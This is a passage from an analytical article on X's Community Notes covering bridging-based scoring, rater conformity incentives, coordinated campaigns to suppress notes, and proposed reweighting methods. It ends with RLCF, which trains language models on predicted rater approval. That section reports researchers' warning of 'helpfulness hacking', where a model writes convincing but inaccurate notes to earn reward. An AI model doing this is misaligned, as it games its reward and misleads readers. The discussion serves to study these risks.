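- It does at least as well on all eight figures as five notes that X has published.
- No note that X marked as not helpful does at least as well as it on all eight.
- Its total support is at least 3.0, or roughly eight typical ratings.
- It would still meet the other conditions after one more rating of the most hostile kind.

Because the rule adds up support instead of averaging it, a favourable rating can no longer lower a note's score. A note also no longer has to overcome nine imaginary ratings.

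Laprevotte replayed the ratings of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026 in the order they arrived. X sometimes asks randomly chosen contributors to rate a note, and Laprevotte set those ratings aside to judge the results.

| | X | Precedent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notes published | 91,670 | 105,019 |
| Notes the other system did not publish | 22,596 | 35,945 |
| Helpful share of random raters' verdicts on those notes | 86.5% | 85.8% |

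X's system and the precedent rule agreed on publishing 69,074 notes, about three quarters of X's total. The precedent rule was a median of 0.9 hours faster on those notes, after allowing for delays in X's system. If X kept its own notes and added the 35,945 that only the precedent rule selected, it would publish 14.9% of notes instead of 10.7%. Random raters liked these additions about as much as the notes that only X had published, but less than X's published notes as a whole (90.8%).

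This is a useful improvement for notes that are merely waiting. But of the extra notes that the rule published before their status was final, 34% would have failed its conditions on the later ratings. The rule also makes it easier for a few cooperating accounts to promote a note, though harder to bring one down. A replay can't show how people would have reacted to the extra notes, which matters because displaying a note changes who rates it.

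Accurate notes that one camp rejects would gain little from the rule, because it bases its standard on notes that X has already published, and most of those had support from both sides. Random raters judged only whether the additions were helpful, so nobody knows how many were accurate.

### The case for requiring broad agreement

Wojcik and colleagues knew that their rule would hide some good notes, but they preferred this to displaying bad ones, which could damage the programme's reputation. They also wanted notes that readers on both sides would accept, because a correction does little good if the people who believe the false claim dismiss it as partisan. In a survey they cite, about 70% of Republicans said professional fact-checkers tend to favour one side.

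Surveys of Twitter users tested this idea. Some people saw only a post that contributors had flagged as potentially misleading, while others also saw a note. In December 2021, bridging notes made people 41% less likely to agree with the post, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. In a separate comparison with notes chosen in other ways, the share of people who found bridging notes helpful was about 3 percentage points higher among Democrats and 10 points higher among Republicans.

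The 41% is probably too high, because the researchers used the same survey to choose among eight algorithms, and the best result in such a comparison is usually partly due to chance. In a new survey of 15,935 people in April 2022, the notes reduced agreement by 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. The April survey did not include notes chosen by the old rule, so the evidence that bridging works better than a majority vote still comes from the December survey.

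In an experiment on Twitter, users who could see notes on posts were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost those posts.

These results support the claim that broadly accepted notes persuade people, but they are weaker support for hiding other notes. Notes chosen by the 84% rule also changed minds, and the April survey used a lower threshold than Twitter did for display, so it could include notes that the public would never have seen. None of the tests measured accuracy. A note was counted as a success if readers disagreed with the post, and a persuasive but mistaken note could also have that effect.

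Other evidence suggests the notes on X are usually right. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. Bridging seems to exclude inaccurate notes more reliably than it approves accurate ones.

A developer can therefore reasonably use displayed notes as examples of good ones. Undisplayed notes are not all bad examples, because they include accurate ones that one camp rejected or too few people rated. Notes with "not helpful" status are a safer source of bad examples. In the two-camp example, a note gets that status only if its average approval across the camps is 12% or less. An accurate note with one camp's solid support would stay at "needs more ratings", and the developer could leave it out of the training data.

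## Rewarding raters who match the outcome: the Rating Impact rule

Bridging can only find agreement between the two sides if contributors rate notes according to their own opinions. In September 2022, Twitter introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a contributor's ratings match a note's final status and falls when they don't. New contributors had to earn points before they could write notes, which gave them a reason to rate the way they expected others to.

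### How contributors gain and lose points

According to the programme's guide, quoted by Social Media Today, contributors gain Rating Impact if they rate a note before it has a status and the note later reaches the status they chose. They lose it if the note instead reaches the opposite status. Ratings made after a note has a status earn nothing, so contributors can't collect points by copying a known result. A note that stays at "needs more ratings" has no final status to match.

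When Twitter announced the rule, it explained that new contributors start at zero points and can write notes once they reach five. Contributors who keep writing notes that end up "not helpful" can lose the ability to write them.

A separate test decides whether a person's ratings count in full. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page of the programme's documentation, gives the formula

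rater helpfulness = (matching ratings − 10 × endorsements of abusive notes) / valid ratings

A valid rating is one made before the contributor could have known the note's status. The second round of scoring leaves out ratings from contributors who score below 0.66, so someone with 100 valid ratings must have matched the result on at least 66 of them. Dates in the documentation suggest that this test existed by May 2022, so contributors had some reason to match the outcome before Rating Impact was introduced.

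### Why it pays to predict

Suppose each match earns one point and each mismatch loses one. A contributor thinks a note is accurate and helpful, but expects that if it gets a status, there is a 70% chance the status will be "not helpful".

| What the contributor does | Expected change in score if the note gets a status |
|---|---|
| Rates it helpful, as they believe | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 |
| Rates it not helpful, as they predict | 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 |
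| Skips it | 0 |

The contributor's own opinion matters here only as a clue to what others will think. An honest rating loses points on average, and the contributor can avoid this by changing the rating or skipping the note.

A note needs some agreement between camps to get a final status, so the rule doesn't simply punish the smaller camp. In the earlier example of two camps, a note that only the larger camp liked got no status, so members of the smaller camp would lose nothing by opposing it. If 20% of the smaller camp also liked the note, it would pass and the other 80% would lose points. The same would happen to the larger camp if the camps' positions on the note were reversed.

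Contributors who disagree with both camps are most at risk. An engineer who can see that a popular note about a power cut is wrong will lose points for saying so, whatever their politics. Contributors may not know how the scoring works, though, and some may assume that the bigger side wins.

### Ratings before and after the rule

Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that contributors had started to conform in *Auditing the Auditors*. They use "minority" to mean the smaller of the two camps of raters, whether or not it was right. They did not check any notes for accuracy.

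The public data contain the ratings but not the viewpoints that the platform infers from them. The researchers therefore reran the platform's published scoring code for each week from June 2022 to May 2023, using all the ratings up to that week. They used the December 2022 code for their main results and repeated the work with part of the May 2025 version. They divided "before" from "after" at 1 October 2022.

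| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller camp's share of raters | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Smaller camp's average distance from the centre | 0.522 | 0.413 |
| Notes' average distance from the centre | 0.451 | 0.408 |
| Correlation between viewpoint match and rating | 0.792 | 0.525 |

The last row covers 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after 1 October, using data from August through December 2022. Viewpoint match is the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's. A correlation of 0.792 means people's ratings followed their viewpoints very closely. When the researchers randomly shuffled the ratings between the two periods, a change as large as the real one was very rare (p = 0.004).

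The fall in average distance is harder to interpret. Alimohammadi and colleagues give confidence intervals of ±0.177 and ±0.215 for the two averages. Taken literally, these intervals overlap so much that the fall could easily be chance. But they may instead describe how much raters differed from each other, in which case they don't show how certain the averages are.

To check whether newcomers had caused the shift, the researchers compared early users, who were active before 1 October, with new users, who joined in the following three months. Between October and January, early users moved an average of 0.049 towards the larger camp, while new users hardly moved. The smaller camp's share of early users fell from 31.4% to 24.8%, while its share of new users fell from 50.3% to 49.5%. With the 2025 code, its share of early users fell less than half as much, from 30.8% to 27.8%.

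### Controversial topics

A contributor who wants to protect their score can also stick to notes that everyone will agree on. Alimohammadi and colleagues sorted notes into controversial subjects, such as politics, war and COVID, and uncontroversial ones, such as films and scams. Oddly, they classed climate as uncontroversial and the argument over whether Lionel Messi or Cristiano Ronaldo is the better footballer as controversial.

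They then measured how often the first note on a post eventually became "helpful". This rate roughly doubled on controversial subjects, from 6.1% to 12.6%, but rose more on uncontroversial ones, from 6.2% to 19.9%. Between the 12 weeks before the cutoff and the 12 weeks after it, the gap widened by 8.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 16.1).

More direct evidence comes from 1,052 people who were active before the change. The share of the smaller camp's ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to the other raters (p = 0.028). Its total number of ratings did not fall, so these people seem to have changed what they rated rather than lost interest.

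The size of any shift away from controversial subjects depends heavily on how the notes are sorted by subject. The main method, which uses the words in each note, could not assign a subject to 64% of notes and agreed with two methods based on language models only about 11% of the time. By all three methods, controversial notes received a smaller share of ratings after the cutoff, but the drop was 4 points with the word-based method and 22 and 29 points with the others.

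### A model of belief against penalty

Alimohammadi and colleagues describe a rater who wants to give an honest rating but also wants to match the result. The rater chooses the rating that gives the highest value of

−(ρ/2) × (rating − own judgement)² − ((1 − ρ)/2) × (rating − expected outcome)²

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the rater puts on their own judgement. The first term is the cost of misreporting what they think, and the second is the expected cost of disagreeing with the result. The best choice is a weighted average:

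rating = ρ × own judgement + (1 − ρ) × expected outcome

The model assumes that ρ is lower on controversial notes, where people feel more pressure to guess the result.

Suppose the smaller camp privately rates a note at 0.9 and the larger camp at 0.4, but everyone expects it to finish at only 0.2. Raters can give any number in this example, and the intercept is again the average of the two camps' ratings minus 0.2, if we ignore the penalty on intercepts.

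| Weight on own judgement (ρ) | Smaller camp's rating | Larger camp's rating | Note intercept | Displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.405 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.18 | No |

With honest ratings, the platform would display the note. At ρ = 0.4 it doesn't, because people expected the note to fail. The gap between the camps also shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2, so the raters look less divided than they are.

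The paper proves that if everyone is honest, the scoring model finds each note's true helpfulness once it has enough data. If raters conform, the model settles on the wrong value for at least one note, however many ratings it receives. True helpfulness here means how helpful honest raters would find a note, so an inaccurate note could still have high true helpfulness.

Conformity also pulls the estimates of raters' viewpoints towards the average. Suppose the average is +0.2, with positive values on the larger camp's side, and each estimate gives 80% of the weight to the rater's true position and 20% to the average. A rater in the smaller camp at −0.5 appears at 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.2, or −0.36. A rater at −0.04 appears at +0.008, in the larger camp. The smaller camp therefore looks smaller and more moderate, as it did in the data after October 2022.

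### Did the rule cause the change?

The rule did not yet fully apply to early users, whose ratings changed most. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* quotes an announcement from 21 December 2022 that required all contributors to earn the right to write notes. Since September, only new contributors had needed to do so. Early users were therefore exempt from this requirement for nearly all of the period in which their ratings became less partisan.

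New users, who were bound by the rule from the start, barely changed how they rated. They may have conformed from their first rating, which would leave no earlier honest ratings for comparison. Early users may also have cared about their scores before they had to, or expected the rule to apply to them eventually. Alimohammadi and colleagues treat the difference between the groups as a sign that the rule changed behaviour, but the timing makes that much less convincing.

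Other things changed at about the same time. Twitter opened the programme's notes to the American public in early October, according to Poynter (2022), and Elon Musk bought the company later that month. Twitter also relaxed its definition of a helpful note, according to a footnote in the study. The researchers did find an abrupt drop around 1 October in how sharply raters split into two peaks (p = 0.003), but this test used nine weeks of data on each side and can't separate the effect of the new rule from that of the public launch. Bertani and colleagues had also seen viewpoints converge after the scoring change in February 2022, months before Rating Impact existed.

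Growth alone could have produced some of the pattern. The scoring model's error in predicting the next week's ratings rose by 76% after the cutoff, which the study presents as another sign of strategic rating. But ratings will also be harder to predict when many new people are joining the programme. The error on the ratings used to fit the model rose even more, by 117%, which suggests that the model had fitted the small early dataset too closely. If so, the initial correlation of 0.792 was probably too high, because the viewpoints came partly from the same ratings.

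Even if the rule did cause the change, the raters may have become fairer rather than more conformist. Someone who used to reject every note from the other side, and now reads each one before deciding, would also move towards the centre, and their viewpoint would predict their ratings less well. The study's main numbers fit this explanation about as well as they fit conformity. Twitter said in the December announcement that the rule had greatly improved the average quality of notes, though it gave no figures.

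The most direct way to tell fairer raters from conforming ones would be to check the notes for accuracy. Fairer raters should approve more of their opponents' accurate notes and fewer of their allies' mistaken ones. Conforming raters would follow the expected result even when it was wrong, so the most useful test cases would be accurate notes that most contributors expected to fail.

A second test could use the five-point requirement. Indicator, a news site, writes that little is known about what motivates contributors, but cites a study in which they seemed to want to correct political rivals. Contributors with that motive would have good reason to conform until they could write notes, and less reason afterwards. If their ratings became more partisan soon after they reached five points, that would suggest they had been conforming, because fairer habits should last.

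The ratings that Chuai and colleagues studied became more partisan once a note was on display, when raters could no longer gain Rating Impact from the note's first status. This is some evidence that raters had been holding back while they could still earn points, but displaying a note also attracts different raters and gives them more to disagree about.

X could also study the ratings it requests at random, which Laprevotte used to judge published notes. Contributors choose most of the notes they rate, so a fall in partisan ratings may only mean that they are avoiding divisive notes. With randomly chosen notes, it would be easier to see whether their judgements had changed. Better still, X could run an experiment in which it tells some contributors that their ratings will never affect their scores.

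Visible partisanship among raters probably fell in late 2022, but it is still quite uncertain how much of the fall Rating Impact caused.

### Weighting raters by how predictable they are

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose a different way to decide whose ratings should count. The platform would first fit its usual model and calculate a residual for every rating, meaning the actual rating minus the predicted one. It would then fit the model again, giving each rater a weight of

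weight = 1 / average squared residual

If one rater's residuals are typically 0.1 and another's are 0.4, their weights are 100 and 6.25, so the first rater counts 16 times as much. A member of the smaller camp can regularly disagree with the larger one and keep a high weight, because the model uses their viewpoint to predict that disagreement.

The researchers tested this on ratings from mid-2023 to mid-2024, using each week's estimates to predict the following week's ratings. The average error was 5.73% lower than with the platform's model, and the median error was 27.99% lower. The method therefore helped a lot with typical ratings but much less with those hardest to predict. The researchers argue that better predictions could let the platform publish notes after fewer ratings, but they did not test that.

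The mathematical case for these weights assumes that everyone rates honestly. Whether the new rule would change people's incentives is a separate question, as Alimohammadi and colleagues accept. The test can't resolve it either, because contributors produced all the data under the existing rules.

The larger problem is that predictable raters are not necessarily accurate. A contributor who approves every note from their own side and rejects every note from the other may be very easy to predict, while the engineer who rejects a mistaken note that both camps like would be hard to predict, at least on that note. Suppose nine of the engineer's ratings have residuals of 0.1, and on the tenth they give 0 where the model predicted 0.9. That tenth rating raises their average squared residual from 0.01 to 0.09 and reduces their weight from 100 to about 11. The method protects people who disagree along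 the usual political line, but it can still penalise an expert for an accurate judgement that nobody else shares.

Laprevotte also cites work that adds a quality figure for each rater to the scoring model.

### Dissent that never reaches the log

A developer who trains on these ratings sees only what contributors submitted. In the example with ρ = 0.4, the smaller camp submitted 0.48 but believed 0.9. Reversing the formula would recover the original judgement:

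own judgement = (0.48 − 0.6 × 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.9

Reversing the formula requires knowing how much weight each rater put on their own judgement and what result they expected, and the log contains neither. An honest rater who thought the note deserved 0.48 would leave the same record. Real contributors have only three ratings, so both raters would probably choose "somewhat helpful". If a rater conforms completely, ρ is zero and the formula can't be reversed at all.

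Giving the smaller camp's ratings more weight afterwards doesn't help. Even if a developer counted each one ten times, the camp's average would still be 0.48. Contributors who skipped the note are missing from the log, so the developer can't distinguish them from people who never saw it. Methods for preserving a 70–30 split in a reward model are limited in the same way, because they can preserve only the split that people recorded.

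Written comments can sometimes show why people voted as they did. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (2026) compares votes with the accompanying text in an online community's decisions, and finds that less involved members were the most likely to defer to a visible consensus. Community Notes raters explain their ratings by ticking boxes, so a developer has much less to compare with each rating.

The developer would do better to collect some ratings separately, from people who can't see the likely result and gain nothing by matching it. Even a small set would give an idea of how far the public ratings differed from what contributors believed.

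## How small groups can keep accurate notes from being shown

X's public data don't show whether a contributor who rates a popular note "not helpful" honestly disagrees with it or wants to keep it off the site. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, avoided this problem by simulating contributors whose intentions they chose, then running the simulated ratings through X's published code.

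### Errors when every rater is honest

Each simulated note had a true helpfulness and a true viewpoint, and each rater had a true leniency and a true viewpoint. A note deserved publication if its true values met X's usual thresholds, including a helpfulness above 0.40. The code received only the ratings. Truong and colleagues compared its decisions with the true values, mainly through two error rates:

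suppression rate = helpful notes left unpublished / all helpful notes

pollution rate = unhelpful notes published / all published notes

Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes are helpful, and the code publishes 60 of them along with 20 unhelpful ones. The suppression rate is 40%, the share of helpful notes left unpublished, and the pollution rate is 25%, the share of published notes that are unhelpful. But the code publishes only about 2% of the 900 unhelpful notes, so someone who checked only that figure would think it very accurate.

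In the first test, 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes. The code suppressed only 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. The formula therefore works well when it has complete information.

On X, each contributor rates a tiny fraction of the notes. The main tests copied that pattern, with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings. That is an average of 92 ratings per note, but they were spread as unevenly as on X. The suppression rate was now above 40% in every condition, even though all the raters were honest. (The paper's discussion section gives a slightly lower range, 30–40%, for the most favourable settings.)

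The suppression rate passed 80% when raters differed widely in leniency. When the notes were strongly polarised, almost 80% of published notes were unhelpful. Both error rates rose if people mostly rated notes from their own side and fell if they mostly rated notes from the other side.

Many of these mistakes probably involve notes close to the threshold. Under the simulation's standard settings, about 95% of raters would approve of a politically neutral note with a true helpfulness of 0.40. About 86% would approve of one at 0.30, which doesn't deserve publication. With 20 ratings each, the first note would get about 19 favourable ratings and the second about 17, and chance can easily reverse that order.

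### Adding raters who act in bad faith

Truong and colleagues then made some of the raters "bad", meaning that they rated unhelpful notes honestly but rated helpful notes as if they were unhelpful. Indiscriminate bad raters did this to every helpful note. Coordinated bad raters did it only to helpful notes on one side of the viewpoint scale, as a group might do to protect its own politicians from correction.

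| | Indiscriminate | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters at which suppression reaches 100% | About 12% | About 20% |
| Notes affected | All helpful notes | Helpful notes on the targeted side |

When 12% of raters were indiscriminately bad, the code published only unhelpful notes. The bad raters didn't need to communicate with each other to cause this. If they misbehaved only about 70% of the time, they had to make up more than 20% of raters to have the same effect.

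Coordinated bad raters had a narrower effect. As their share rose past 20%, the code published only about 1% of the targeted notes, down from about 20%, while notes on the other side were largely unaffected. Readers would still see plenty of good notes and might not notice that nearly all of them corrected the same side.

The abstract's figure of 5–20% covers a range of conditions. Attackers had to make up 19% of raters to suppress 90% of the notes they targeted when honest raters were unpolarised and rated notes from both sides equally. In the mix of polarisation and selective rating most vulnerable to attack, as little as 5% of raters was enough. Attacks were easier when raters tended to rate the other side's notes, although this habit had reduced errors when everyone was honest.

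These are shares of all raters, spread over thousands of notes. X's data contained 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be nearly 58,000 people. But a real group can concentrate on a few notes, where it only needs to be a large share of those notes' raters. In the earlier example, a note with 36 ratings just passed the threshold with a score of 0.4003. Five "not helpful" ratings, each 0.2 below the baseline, would lower its score to 0.34. The drop would be smaller if all five raters were on the same side, since the formula would attribute part of their opposition to viewpoint, and a note that started far above the threshold would still be shown.

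### Why the filter for unreliable raters fails

X filters out people whose ratings often disagree with a note's final status. In the simulation, this filter caught nearly all the bad raters while they were rare, but suddenly stopped catching them as they became more common, because bad raters help decide the status X checks them against.

Suppose a bad rater and an honest rater both rate the same 100 notes, of which 60 are helpful and 40 are not. The honest rater judges every note correctly. The bad rater rates all 100 as unhelpful, which is correct for only 40. To stay in the rater pool, each must match the final status of at least 66% of the notes.

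| What happens to the 60 helpful notes | Bad rater's matches | Honest rater's matches |
|---|---|---|
| X publishes all of them | 40 of 100 (40%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |
| 20 are published and 40 get no final status | 40 of 60 (67%) | 60 of 60 (100%) |
| 20 are published and 40 become "not helpful" | 80 of 100 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

In the middle row, the bad rater passes the filter because notes without a final status don't count. In the bottom row, the filter keeps the bad rater and removes the honest one.

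Similarly, most of the people the filter removed in the simulation were honest, even when it caught many of the coordinated bad raters. Switching it off made little difference to the error rates. Truong and colleagues suggest looking instead for people who undervalue notes that X has published, though that would also catch honest critics of a mistaken note.

### How closely the simulation resembles X

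The simulated raters followed X's own formula. Each had a single viewpoint, and they were split into two political groups of equal size. The researchers argue that this is the easiest test the code could face, since real people disagree in more complicated ways. That seems right for the errors that occur without bad raters, but the simulated bad raters were unrealistically capable because they always knew which notes were truly helpful.

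The researchers matched the overall mix of simulated ratings to that on X, with 59.6% helpful and 37.4% not helpful. However, several combinations of settings produce that mix, and the code published about 20% of simulated notes when there were no bad raters, roughly twice the share on X. The real notes and raters must therefore differ from the simulated ones in some important way.

The simulation also represents helpfulness as a number, which doesn't measure accuracy. Its worst pollution rates probably don't describe X as it is now. If 80% of published notes on X were bad, the study of COVID-19 vaccine notes that Laprevotte cites would be unlikely to have found 98% of those notes accurate. The suppression rates are easier to believe, given how many notes on X never get enough ratings.

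Truong and colleagues used the code that X released on 27 June 2025, after X had announced a defence against coordinated rating in May. When the code finds suspicious correlations between ratings, it stops those ratings from "contributing to notes achieving helpful status" (X, quoted in BetaNews, *X uses 'robustness update' to improve its flawed Community Notes system*, 2025). X's statement covers only ratings that help a note to appear, but the bad raters in the simulation were trying to keep notes hidden. Social Media Today read the statement more broadly, as meaning that X would count coordinated votes in either direction as coming from one user.

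The programme has changed since then. A public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews moderation decisions by Meta, mentions a new scoring method that X began to pilot in November 2025, and links it to complaints that notes were slow to appear rather than to manipulation. Eight AI bots also wrote 50.3% of the notes visible in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Having more notes doesn't protect any of them from hostile raters. Truong and colleagues have published their code, so anyone could repeat the tests on the current version.

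### Campaigns against notes on X

CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), an investigation by the Tow Center at Columbia University, documented the Telegram campaign mentioned earlier. Shadow of Ezra, a channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, had posted on X that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. A note disputing this became visible after about three hours, then disappeared after the channel asked its subscribers to rate it down. The Tow Center found at least twenty other such requests from Shadow of Ezra and another channel, The General.

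The note seems to have been accurate, since there is no credible evidence for the claim about Kennedy. It is less certain that the campaign caused it to disappear, because many displayed notes disappear anyway and the investigation did not identify which raters had come from Telegram.

Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* is better evidence of organised rating because it tracks particular accounts. During the 2024 British election, five accounts worked to remove notes from 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and others linked to the Conservative Party. They wrote notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes with identical wording, and voted against 97% of the corrective notes on the same posts. Indicator found that an unusually high share of these corrective notes lost their helpful status, but it could not establish who ran the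 accounts.

Five accounts may have been enough to tip notes that were close to the threshold. But Chuai and colleagues found that notes on posts like these disappear more often anyway, so some would probably have disappeared even without the campaign. A fair comparison would use notes on similar posts by politicians whom the five accounts ignored. Indicator also reports that the group's arguments were sometimes correct, so not every note the group opposed was accurate.

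The Federalist's *‘Block Community Notes We Don’t Like’* (2024) made a similar allegation about the American left, accusing Kamala Harris's presidential campaign of organising volunteers through Discord, a chat service, to manipulate X. The Federalist is a conservative outlet and its account is uncorroborated, so the article is weak evidence that the tactic worked or even was widely used.

### Accurate notes that fail without a campaign

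Organised groups may account for only a small part of the problem. In a 2022 paper, Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied partisanship in the early programme, then called Birdwatch. According to a summary of the paper by Chuai and colleagues, contributors were more likely to rate a note unhelpful if its author supported the other party, and they tended to write notes on their opponents' posts. People acting independently in this way can produce much the same pattern of ratings as a group that has agreed on its targets.

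Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish coordinated manipulation from personal bias and partisan disagreement in their data. They found that displayed notes had about 16% lower odds of disappearing on posts by right-leaning authors than on posts by left-leaning ones. This gap could reflect organised rating, differences in the notes, or differences in who chose to rate them.

A false rumour about the June 2026 primary for mayor of Los Angeles is an unusually clear case because election records settled the facts. Posts on X claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. According to DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, a news agency's automated feed had updated some candidates' totals a minute before it updated Pratt's. Pratt had received 21,870 votes across the two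 updates, more than either main rival.

DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly said the claim was false, and X displayed none of them. A tracking tool from Toronto Metropolitan University classed nearly all the notes as having enough ratings but no consensus.

In this case, X hid every note that a researcher had found accurate when checking against an outside standard. DiResta blames partisan deadlock and doesn't identify any organised group. Bridging also blocked eight notes that defended the rumour, so it stopped some misinformation. But hiding both kinds of note left the false posts uncorrected.

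A defence against coordinated accounts would not have helped these notes, because there was nothing for it to remove. Laprevotte's requirement that a note be able to survive one more hostile rating would not have helped either, because the notes had never passed.

### Giving raters different amounts of influence

X's formula counts everyone's opinion of a note's quality equally after adjusting for leniency and viewpoint. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes giving more influence to people whose past ratings followed the quality of notes more closely. To predict a person's rating, it multiplies the note intercept, which it calls note quality, by a number for that person called quality sensitivity. The rest of X's formula stays the same, so if everyone's sensitivity is 1, the result is X's existing formula. A rater whose sensitivity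 is 0 has no direct influence on the quality estimate.

The method estimates sensitivity from each person's adjusted ratings, meaning what is left after subtracting the overall mean, their leniency and the effect of viewpoint. If these rise and fall in step with the estimated quality of the notes, sensitivity is about 1. If they are unrelated to it, sensitivity falls towards 0. New raters start at 1, and a penalty keeps them close to it until there is enough evidence to move them. Leaving out the penalty on notes, the quality score is then

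note quality = sum of (sensitivity × adjusted rating) / sum of sensitivity²

Suppose ten raters with a sensitivity of 1 have adjusted ratings of +0.5 for a note, and four raters with a sensitivity of 0.5 have adjusted ratings of −0.5. The note scores (5 − 2)/14, or 0.21, if all raters have equal influence, and (5 − 1)/11, or 0.36, with the new weights.

Goyal and colleagues tested this on 45 million ratings of 365,431 mostly political notes from May to October 2024. To check whether sensitivity was a real trait, they split each person's ratings into two random halves and estimated sensitivity from each half. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.41 overall and 0.89 among people with at least 500 ratings. The differences in influence were fairly small. The median rater kept almost exactly the same influence as before, and the lowest 1% kept up to 48% of it.

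The new method needed 26–40% fewer ratings than X's formula to reach the same precision (for example, about 56 instead of 80). Faster estimates would help accurate notes that are waiting for ratings, but Goyal and colleagues measured the reduction only on notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings. Notes in small languages may not benefit as much.

"Precision" here means how close a score is to the one the same method gave a few days later, when more ratings had come in. A method that quickly settled on the wrong answer would therefore also score as precise. The researchers also simulated ratings of notes whose true quality was known. When half the raters were bad, the new method's squared error was 37% lower than the existing formula's.

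### Tests against coordinated attacks

To test resistance to manipulation, Goyal and colleagues formed 100 groups of real contributors, each drawn from one side of the viewpoint scale. They then added "not helpful" ratings from each group to high-scoring notes from the other side. Each group had between 10 and 80 members and targeted as many notes as it had members.

The new method reduced the squared movement of targeted notes by 8% with the smallest groups and by 39% with groups of 40. Squaring makes the improvement look larger. With groups of 40, the typical movement fell by 22%, from about 0.48 to 0.38 standard deviations. The researchers did not report how many notes would have lost their place on the site. They say the method reduces the effect of attacks but does not prevent them.

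Even the largest attack involved 7,756 people, or about 2% of the raters in the data, compared with 5–20% in Truong and colleagues' simulation. The test in which half the raters were bad does not show what a larger coordinated attack would do, because those raters voted by party, voted at random, or always gave the same answer, so many of their errors cancelled out. Truong and colleagues' bad raters all pushed helpful notes down. If enough people do that, they can change the notes' estimated quality, and honest raters will then appear insensitive to it. Goyal and colleagues recognise that groups could shift the benchmark this way, and that people could build up a good record before misusing it.

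### Could the new weights discount an accurate minority?

Sensitivity measures how well a person's ratings follow an estimate made from everyone's ratings, so it may partly reward conformity. Goyal and colleagues reply that the viewpoint term already accounts for ordinary political disagreement, so someone who regularly opposes the other side's notes for partisan reasons should not lose influence for that alone.

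Their data offer some support for this. Average sensitivity was 0.976 on one side of the viewpoint scale and 1.009 on the other, and people with extreme viewpoints scored only slightly lower than moderates. When the researchers weighted raters by predictability, much as Alimohammadi and colleagues propose, people with extreme viewpoints gained the most influence.

The engineer from the earlier example is harder to protect, because viewpoint doesn't explain an expert's objection to a note that both camps like. Suppose half the notes the engineer rates have an estimated quality of +0.5 and half have −0.5. The engineer's adjusted ratings normally match these values but have the opposite sign whenever the engineer disagrees with the consensus. With the penalty used in the study, sensitivity would be roughly:

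| Share of notes on which the engineer disagrees | After 10 ratings | After 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

With this method, one disagreement in ten reduces the engineer's influence only slightly, whereas under Alimohammadi and colleagues' weights it could remove almost 90% of it. But an expert who mainly rates notes on a subject that most people misunderstand might disagree half the time. That expert's influence would shrink as the disagreements accumulated, and after 100 ratings almost none would be left, even if every objection was correct.

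Goyal and colleagues expect an expert who spots a flaw that most raters miss to gain influence once later ratings confirm the objection, provided that the consensus eventually moves towards the truth. The consensus may do so with breaking news, where the facts come out within days. It is less likely to with a lasting misconception, or with a note that receives few ratings after its first day.

Groups of people could lose influence in the same way if they disagree along an axis that the formula doesn't include. Andreou and Sirivianos found that trust in institutions may be such an axis. On a vaccine note, the method might discount the ratings of people who distrust health agencies or of people who trust them, depending on which group had less effect on the note's estimated quality. Goyal and colleagues repeated their prediction and efficiency tests with two viewpoint axes, and most of the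 improvement remained, but they did not examine whether the second axis changed who lost influence.

Notes about the Los Angeles vote count could help settle the question, since their accuracy is known. Researchers could calculate each rater's sensitivity from other notes, then see whether people with high sensitivity were more likely to approve of the 51 correct notes. They would need many such cases, including some where most raters were wrong for reasons unrelated to party.

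## Models trained on community reception: fact-checking notes and research papers

Developers can also use Community Notes ratings to train a language model to write notes that raters will like. Any bias in the ratings would then affect which notes the model writes, as well as which ones X displays.

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed this under the name reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). Several of them work on Community Notes at X. In their plan, people and language models both write notes, but only people rate them.

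### Turning predicted ratings into a reward

RLCF would work in four steps:

1. The developer trains a reward model on past ratings to predict how different kinds of contributors would rate a note.
2. The language model drafts a note, and the reward model predicts a rating from each kind of contributor.
3. The developer combines these predictions into an expected note intercept, the score X uses to find notes that people with opposing viewpoints both like.
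4. The developer uses that intercept as the reward and trains the language model to raise it.

A simpler system could predict the intercept directly, but predicting the separate ratings lets the developer see who is expected to object.

Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn "helpfulness hacking", or writing notes that sound neutral and convincing but are inaccurate. They expect the risk to grow as models get better at assembling evidence for almost any claim. They also think a model rewarded only for the predicted score would quickly settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style.

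One suggestion for keeping notes from becoming bland is to give an extra reward for new styles or lines of research. A second is to help raters spot errors by having one AI criticise each note while another defends it.

### A true sentence that costs approval

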